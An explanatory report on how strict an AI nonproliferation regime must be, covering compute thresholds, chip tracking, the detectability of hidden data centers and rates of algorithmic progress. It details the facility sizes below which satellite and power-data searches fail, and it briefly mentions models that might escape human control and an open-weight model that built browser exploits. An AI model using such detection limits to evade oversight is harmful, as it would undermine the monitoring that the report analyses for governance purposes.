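# Threat assumptions that determine how strict an AI nonproliferation regime must be

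## What a nonproliferation regime for AI is and what makes one sufficient

An AI nonproliferation regime is the full set of rules, monitoring and enforcement that governments would use to stop anyone from building or spreading dangerous AI systems. The name comes from nuclear arms control. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes nonproliferation treaties, which try to deny states the technology behind a weapon, from treaties that ban or limit only the weapon itself. No government has built a full regime for AI, but parts of one exist. For example, the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022.

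Researchers have meanwhile drafted more complete regimes, which vary widely in what they require. Some would license a few companies, while others would account for almost every AI chip in the world and forbid whole lines of research. Researchers disagree partly about politics and values and partly about the danger itself, such as how much hardware a dangerous system needs or how many people could build one. A threat parameter is a fact about the danger whose value changes how strict a regime must be.

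### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the largest systems. To train a model, a developer passes huge quantities of text or images through it, and a program adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, this way. Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands. Some developers publish their weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download these "open weights" and run the model without repeating or paying for the training.

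Compute means either the calculation used to train or run a model, or the hardware that performs it. FLOP measures the total number of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s measures how many the hardware performs per second. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in training, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that. A single H100 would therefore need about 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 of them would need eleven weeks. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, so two chips with half the speed of an H100 count as one H100-equivalent.

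A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required companies to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and any single-site cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at top speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term for the quantity of compute at which a violation of an agreement becomes possible. It also defines an enforcement breaking point, the threshold or facility size below which a given enforcement measure stops working. For example, a satellite search relies on spotting cooling equipment that a large data center cannot easily do without, so it fails for data centers too small to need it.

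### From licences to surveillance

The lightest regimes register or license developers. Companies that train the largest models tell the authorities what they are training and share the results of safety tests, and under a licensing system they also wait for permission. These rules cover a few dozen organisations. Regimes that also monitor large data centers cover their owners, who report where their clusters are, check the identity of customers who rent a lot of compute, and may have to admit inspectors. Since most AI developers rent their chips, cloud companies hold much of the information regulators would want.

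A regime that tracks every AI chip covers small owners too. Manufacturers record each chip from fabrication to installation, sellers may not ship chips outside the regime, and owners must keep theirs at approved sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware, outside a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research, on the reasoning that a cap on hardware does not stop people from learning to do more with the hardware they have. Such restrictions apply to scientists and their employers, and officials check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

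The strictest regime would control ordinary computers and monitor individuals. It would cover owners of gaming PCs, and the authorities would need some way of knowing what people do with their computers at home. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting consumer hardware from compute controls, mainly to protect privacy and to keep regulators from gaining too much power.

The ranking is rough. A ban on one narrow line of research may affect fewer people than a global chip register, but many would find it more intrusive because it limits what scientists may investigate and publish. A regime can also combine measures from several levels, as Scher and colleagues' does.

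### Why most proposals start with compute

AI development takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues compared these inputs and concluded that compute is the easiest to govern. Compute also matters a great deal because more of it has reliably produced more capable systems, and developers of notable systems increased their training compute by a factor of about 350 million in the thirteen years before 2024.

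Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a heavy power connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Data and algorithms are not, because they can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for the talent of a research team.

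The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. AI chips are also distinct from ordinary electronics. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a regime could in principle control them and leave almost every other computer alone.

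Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, a conflict of interest that four of their co-authors, including Heim and Anderljung, acknowledge in a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI. That summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, also describes the limits of the argument. Most of the advantages of governing compute apply to large amounts of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models take. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. As algorithms and hardware improve, more capabilities become achievable with amounts of compute that nobody would notice.

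According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on, including chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime could manage without such tools, because inspectors can work on site and cut the power if doubt remains. Cutting the power preserves safety but also stops any useful work the chips were doing.

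### Uranium and glass

An AI nonproliferation regime is modeled on the control of nuclear material. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce, so governments can concentrate on mines, enrichment plants and stockpiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites and checks records of who made the material and where it went. Analysts estimate each state's "breakout time", the least time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Nine states have the bomb, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. For AI, chips correspond to the enrichment equipment and a trained model corresponds to the enriched uranium.

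Some differences from the nuclear case favour AI controls. Each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. Other differences make AI controls harder. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards have a harder time finding them. Sastry and colleagues consider copying the most serious difference. Someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and can skip the compute-intensive step that the regime was guarding, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that anyone can "bottle up" AI. They regard it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, already in too many hands, and expect more from agreements on particular military uses. Their objection is strongest against a general ban on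 AI. It is weaker against controls on the few systems that take tens of thousands of chips to train, as long as the dangerous systems are all in that group.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had not required a scarce ingredient. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard first tries to keep this secret, but he cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and each person he tells may tell others. A government ban on nuclear physics also fails, because dismissed students and professors speculate about the reason for it, and scientists abroad find the answer independently. The authorities then try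 to remove the materials, but metal, glass and batteries are everywhere, and people hide what they own.

Punishment is not enough either. Bostrom supposes that every large population contains an "apocalyptic residual", people who would carry out mass destruction even if they would suffer badly for it, and he finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Threats do not deter them, which leaves preventive policing thorough enough for the state to intervene while someone is still preparing the act. Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the feeds, and officers intervene when it flags something. He adds that a sudden discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, far too little time for a state to build such a system, so it would have to exist beforehand, at least in standby form.

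How strict the controls must be depends on how much harm one weapon could do as well as on how many people could build one. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom hesitates to call this a threat to civilization. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions in that year, civilization would probably end within a few years.

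Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists, and he leaves open whether the dangers of surveillance and strong world government outweigh the protection they would offer. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance. For AI, the thought experiment is useful mainly as one end of a scale. The problem resembles controlling glass if a dangerous system needs only a few gaming computers, and controlling uranium if it needs 100,000 specialised chips.

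### What "minimum sufficient" means

The minimum sufficient regime is the least intrusive regime that keeps the chance of catastrophe below a stated level for a stated period. In symbols, a regime R is sufficient if

P(catastrophe within T years | R, θ) ≤ ε

where T is the period, ε is the risk that people are prepared to live with, and θ stands for the threat parameters, including who the possible builders are. The minimum sufficient regime is the R that meets this condition with the least intrusion. "Catastrophe" needs a definition as well. Scher and colleagues have human extinction chiefly in mind, while Bostrom sets the bar at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A regime might pass one test and fail the other.

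Whether a regime is sufficient depends on whom it is meant to stop. A licensing law can be enough for companies that obey the law but useless against a state with a secret program. Chip tracking may stop that state without hindering a small group that has downloaded open weights.

How long a regime must last matters just as much. If ε is one per cent and the danger is the same every year, a regime that must last five years can tolerate a yearly risk of about one in 500, and one that must last thirty years can tolerate about one in 3,000. The danger will probably change over time, though. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that later advances in AI could weaken it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect only when a capability spreads, in which case T should be the time society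 needs to prepare for it.

Lamberth and Scharre point out that arms control succeeds by degrees and that even the best treaties have violators. Violations are tolerable when each one does limited harm. If a single violation could be the catastrophe, the acceptable remaining risk, ε, has to be very small, and perhaps no regime that people would accept, or no regime at all, can meet that limit.

Writers on enforcement often use "sufficient" in a narrower sense. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the technical task complete when no monitored site breaks the rules, every new chip enters a monitored site, and no hidden facility exceeds the threshold. They ask for "high confidence" without giving a number, and they leave aside law, politics and what happens after inspectors find a violation. A regime can therefore meet their technical conditions and still fail because nobody acts on a violation.

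The word "minimum" is there because strictness has costs of its own. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive compute controls could leak private data, invite abuse by officials and companies, and entrench authoritarian governments. Anyone who asks for a stricter regime therefore owes an account of the facts that make a milder one insufficient. The parameters that bear on this are:

- how much compute a dangerous system needs, and how small a facility could supply it;
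- how fast algorithmic progress lowers that amount;
- whether many small, distant sites can train one model together;
- how many AI chips already exist outside anyone's control;
- whether the harm arises in training or only once someone runs the model;
- how many actors could build such a system, and how likely it is that at least one does;
- whether those actors are careful developers who make mistakes or people who intend harm;
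- whether defenses can keep up as dangerous capabilities spread.

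## How much compute a dangerous system needs and what size of facility can be found

Treaty drafts set their limits in FLOP, but inspectors look for chips, power lines and buildings. With a few assumptions, one can estimate the chips, power and building space needed to exceed a limit, and so judge whether anyone could find the facility.

### From FLOP to a building

Chips spend part of a run waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilization, meaning 40 per cent of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. The number of chips is then

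chips = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per chip per day × days)

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 290 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

A hundred days is a realistic length for a large training run. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, for 90 to 120 days. The other assumptions are less certain. With the 30 per cent utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume, every chip count rises by a third. A developer who trained entirely on 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would need half as many chips, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses this 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second, to define an H100-equivalent.

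Training for longer makes a bigger difference. A developer willing to train for a year needs little more than a quarter of the chips, so limiting the size of a facility does not by itself limit how much compute a training run can use. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Koopmanschap and Barten allow roughly one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 10²⁶ run needs 29 megawatts and an industrial site, while the 10²⁴ run needs 0.3 megawatts and would fit in about three 12-metre containers. Newer chips do more computation per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts each. Observers outside a building can see its power and cooling but not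 its FLOP, so a building of a given size will conceal more compute as chips improve.

The H100-based conversion is still reasonably accurate at the top of the scale. For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, it gives 14 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives 10 gigawatts and about 3.7 million chips of a newer type.

### Why hidden facilities are the weak point

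Koopmanschap and Barten set three technical conditions for enforcement, which correspond to the tasks of policing monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They examine how each task changes as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, and find that only the search for undeclared chips becomes intractable.

Inside a monitored site, inspectors can watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the results match. They check chips individually, so a violation does not automatically escape detection because it needs fewer chips. Costs do rise as violations need fewer chips, because more owners can then break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their argument to specialised AI chips and leave open whether outside measurements can verify every chip that lacks built-in security.

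Inspectors who locate a site may still know little about what its owner trains there. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, so a single forbidden run of that size would use less than a twentieth of its monthly capacity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software classifiers that use signals such as power and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

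To keep new chips inside the regime, officials track them and halt production at any plant they cannot monitor. Stealing a few hundred chips is easier than stealing 100,000, but tracking does not suddenly stop working at any particular cluster size. Control over factories is less durable. Secret plants cannot make leading AI chips today, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to remain true for some years, but such a plant might become feasible if a dangerous system eventually needed much less hardware. The plant would still be larger and easier to spot than the data center it supplied, so the search for data centers would fail before the search for plants did.

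In that search, officials can trace chips through sales records, permits, informants and whistleblowers, and find buildings through satellites or electricity data. Both kinds of evidence weaken as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people and looks more like its neighbours. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's results with the conversion above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 100 days | Visible cooling | Prospects for a search |
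|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Very large plant | Detectable; hard to conceal, though a hidden site remains possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable; a concealed site could escape notice |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder, even without concealment |
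| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outward sign |

Data centers become easier to find near 10,000 H100-equivalents because of the economics of cooling. Cooling towers pay for themselves only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, against 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so an array of towers beside it looks out of place. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as many other businesses. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these show the same ordinary exterior in more detail, and the aircraft need access to the airspace.

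Electricity data has a similar problem. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines. Worldwide, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so an official with the electricity records would still have many sites to visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. Satellite images and electricity records are more useful together, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual load.

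Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. The figure rests on one open-source analysis, a data-center classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. We therefore can't tell from this analysis where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection fails. Further effort might lower the limit, and intelligence agencies may already be able to detect smaller sites than open researchers can.

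Deliberate concealment increases the size of facility that could go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. They offer only a rough ceiling, based on the number of chips with no known owner, which is on the order of a million. If officials track every new chip, they need to search mainly once, when the agreement begins.

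A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could repeat GPT-4's training within a few months. In a year it could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold above which President Biden's order required companies to report a training run.

### Where danger might begin

Whether such a site matters depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. The largest training runs so far offer one reference point. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

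GPT-6 Astra was probably larger, but its size was published as a number of chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Epoch AI's figures for the same family of chips imply that each chip performs about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If 100,000 of them ran for the whole 90 to 120 days at 30 per cent utilization, the total would be 1.3 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about half that if the training was 16-bit. This is only a rough calculation from press estimates.

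Nobody has caused a catastrophe with any of these models, meaning mass death or the collapse of civilization. That is weak evidence that a dangerous system needs more compute than these models did, because people are still discovering what existing models can do, and a later developer could use better methods to get a more dangerous model from the same compute.

Some harmful capabilities have already spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download this model, so a limit on future training runs would come too late to contain it. But a browser attack is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the test provides little evidence about the compute needed for a model that could help design a pandemic or escape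 human control.

Treaty drafters have had to choose a limit anyway. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. Reaching the lowest limit in 100 days would take 290 H100s, and reaching the highest in the same time would take 290,000. Each limit reflects its drafters' caution and political judgment as well as their beliefs about danger, so they disagree less about the facts than the spread suggests. Even so, the limits span most of the range from a facility that fits in a few containers to one of the largest data centers in the world.

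A theoretical estimate from 2023 is much higher. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training compute, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose scientific writing is indistinguishable from an expert's. Their answer was about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly a hundred million times the compute used in the largest training runs of 2026. This is best treated as a loose upper bound, because it assumes no improvement in methods and because a model could help someone do great harm long before it matched experts in every science.

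There are several reasons why nobody can narrow this range much:

- A figure in FLOP holds only for one set of training methods, and better methods lower it.
- "Dangerous" covers different abilities, and a specialised model may acquire one of them cheaply. AlphaFold 2, the protein model, took less than 10²³ FLOP.
- Capabilities sometimes jump. Performance usually rises with compute, but Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, note "occasional surprising leaps".
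- A developer can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but cannot run the same test on a model ten times larger that does not exist yet.

The uncertainty looks smaller when measured in time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in about seventeen months, and the gap between limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ equals a little over four years of growth. If growth continues and danger begins at ten times the size of today's largest runs, there are less than two years to build a regime.

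### How well compute predicts danger

All of this treats training compute as a measure of danger, but it is only an indirect one. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made an influential case for compute thresholds in 2024, when both the United States and the European Union had adopted them. They saw a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. In 2025, Heim, Pistillo and colleagues again supported using thresholds this way and added that regulators need a way to update them.

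The main argument for the filter is practical. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Two parties can also check a compute figure, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

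Training compute is only a loose guide to a model's abilities, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method. When compute overstates a model's abilities, as it did here, a regulator only examines a model unnecessarily. It is more serious when compute understates them. This can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, so that the small model can do more than its own training compute suggests.

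Outsiders also have trouble measuring the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the European nor the American threshold included an independent way to check the figures developers reported. Where developers disclose too little, researchers have to estimate. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for scores that matched those of models already known to exceed it. This method is more likely to miss a large run that produced a poor model, so the resulting lists probably make compute look like a slightly better predictor of ability than it is.

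These flaws matter more if the threshold triggers a ban than if it triggers reporting. Under a reporting rule, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, and regulators can correct a mistake later. Under a ban, the same mistake forbids useful work, and a dangerous model just below the threshold could cause the catastrophe the regime was meant to prevent. Pistillo and colleagues make a strong case for a threshold that triggers reporting and testing, but their argument supports a ban only if the drafters leave a wide safety margin, which would also ban many harmless models.

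The two uses of a threshold also require it to change in opposite directions over time. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030 under different assumptions about investment. A regulator with a fixed staff would want to raise the threshold as the number of models grows, and some researchers have already recommended a tenfold increase in the European threshold. A nonproliferation regime has to lower its threshold, because improved methods let people reach the same dangerous ability with less compute. A government that used one threshold for both purposes would eventually fail at one of them.

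### What each range requires

If danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator needs about 290,000 H100s for 100 days and 290 megawatts of power, which few organisations can assemble. Licensing the largest developers, inspecting large data centers and using satellites to look for undeclared sites could be enough. Inspectors would still need to know what runs inside declared sites, since a very large site can fit a forbidden run among its permitted work.

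At 10²⁶ FLOP, the site needs about 29,000 H100s. Satellites should find it if the owner does not try to hide it, so the same regime works against ordinary companies. It does not work against a state with a secret program, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of this size. In that case, the regime must also track chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies.

If a dangerous system needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with 2,900 H100s drawing about 3 megawatts would be enough, and satellites would be little help in finding a site that small. Enforcement would then depend on knowing who owns the chips. Licensing alone would bind only the developers who apply for a licence, so governments would also need a register of new chips, compulsory declarations of existing ones, and protection for employees who report undeclared sites.

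If a dangerous system needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, 290 chips are enough, and the register has to include small owners. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues fits this assumption. It allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on that many would take about five years. Chips that went missing before the register began would remain a danger, and searchers would have little chance of finding 290 of them. That is a reason to restrict research too, since each improvement in methods reduces the number of missing chips needed.

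An opponent that can take a year needs only about a quarter of the chips in each of these cases, so a regime meant to stop patient states should plan for smaller sites.

If a dangerous system needs 10²³ FLOP or less, 29 or fewer H100s would be enough. Ordinary graphics cards could plausibly replace them, so a hardware-based regime would have to cover home computers and their users. It would also outlaw many existing AI models, since at least 324 had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025.

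## How fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute requirement

The compute needed for a dangerous system falls every year because researchers find better training methods and data. A regime that catches every dangerous run in its first year will later miss some, even if its inspectors and satellites still work just as well. How soon that happens depends mainly on the pace of algorithmic progress, and the best-known estimates of that pace differ by a factor of twenty.

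### How long a compute limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous system needs C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year. After t years it is C/rᵗ. A regime that can catch training runs down to a size of F FLOP works until the requirement drops to F, so

lifetime in years = ln(C/F) ÷ ln(r)

If the regime can catch runs that use one hundredth of the compute a dangerous system needs today, C/F is 100. The regime then lasts 4.2 years if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, but only 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold a year.

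| Yearly fall in the requirement (r) | Lifetime if C/F = 10 | Lifetime if C/F = 100 | Lifetime if C/F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At a given r, each tenfold reduction in F gains a government the same amount of time. A government that can already find a site with 2,900 H100s, enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, would have to register many small owners of chips to find sites with 290. This further intrusion would gain it about two years at r = 3, but less than seven months at r = 60, where methods improve faster.

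The same formula gives how strict a regime must be to last a chosen period. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and the regime must last ten years, then at r = 3 officials must eventually catch runs of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which five H100s could finish in 100 days. At r = 10, they would have to catch runs of 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could finish in about four minutes. That last figure is not a serious forecast, because presumably every method needs some minimum amount of compute. But nobody knows what that minimum is, and the formula is much safer to use over a few years than over decades.

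### Where the estimates come from

The usual source for r = 3 is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Anson Ho of Epoch AI co-wrote. The researchers used data on 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model that predicts a language model's error from its size, training data and date. They then calculated how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same error. They studied only pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from bulk text, and not post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

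Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at newer models. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to be informative, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute in this way:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. In comparisons of different-sized models that Meta had trained with the same recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods and data was worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

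The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models in three families. The two older families, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, give rates of 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range for k is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

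The highest of the well-known estimates comes from Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher picked a score on an index of ten benchmarks, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through those models to see how fast the compute requirement fell. Scher repeated this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was 16× per year, and an average using weights that Scher chose by judgment was about 60×. Scher's best guess is 20× per year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

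Some of the lines pass through only two or three models, so the estimates vary widely. The compute requirement falls twofold a year at one score and 30,000-fold at another. As a check, Scher compared two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to a roughly fortyfold fall per year. This is a real example of very fast progress, though Scher picked the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient.

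In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. Other objections remained. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and newer "reasoning" models use more compute at inference, so their training compute understates the total compute needed for a given result. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 was too low, and the two researchers' forecasts were much closer than their argument suggests. Asked in effect to bet on one benchmark score, Shah expected the compute needed to reach it to fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, and Scher expected twentyfold.

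Part of the remaining gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has achieved it. Followers have an easier time because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's output. Ho and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the improvement in methods at the frontier, and they left out models they knew had learned from larger ones.

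The rate a regime should assume depends on whether a dangerous system already exists. Rates of 3 to 10 are the better guide if officials are trying to prevent the first one, because there is nothing yet to copy. If one company has already built such a system and officials are trying to stop others from copying it, the catch-up rates apply, and a hundredfold margin may disappear in under two years.

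Newer reviews have not narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, though its author says the guess might change from one day to the next. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Under Epoch AI's range, a hundredfold margin would last between 1.2 and 6.6 years, and a cautious government would plan for the shorter time.

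### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these rates describe a period when developers were free to train ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found evidence that much of the progress came from this freedom to scale up. The study trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and underlies nearly all current chatbots. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run: the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

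Their results, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, imply that a modern transformer is more than 20,000 times as efficient as an LSTM. Most of that gain comes from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other improvements they tested added little and worked about equally well at any size. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from a few old ideas that yielded larger gains as developers built bigger models. A cap on the size of training runs would stop those gains from growing, and a developer confined to small runs would never have received the full benefit.

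If that is right, r would fall once a regime took effect, and the regime would last longer than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models' abilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. Data can help small runs a great deal. Distillation, for example, let DistilBERT, an early small language model, keep 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the larger model's compute.

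Distillation requires a better model to learn from. A regime that stopped all large runs would stop the supply of new teacher models, although anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep distilling from it. Catch-up would therefore probably be slower under such a regime than it has been in the past, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Cheaper chips

Better methods reduce the operations a system needs, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) treats the two together because an actor with a fixed budget benefits from both. It cites a 2023 estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years.

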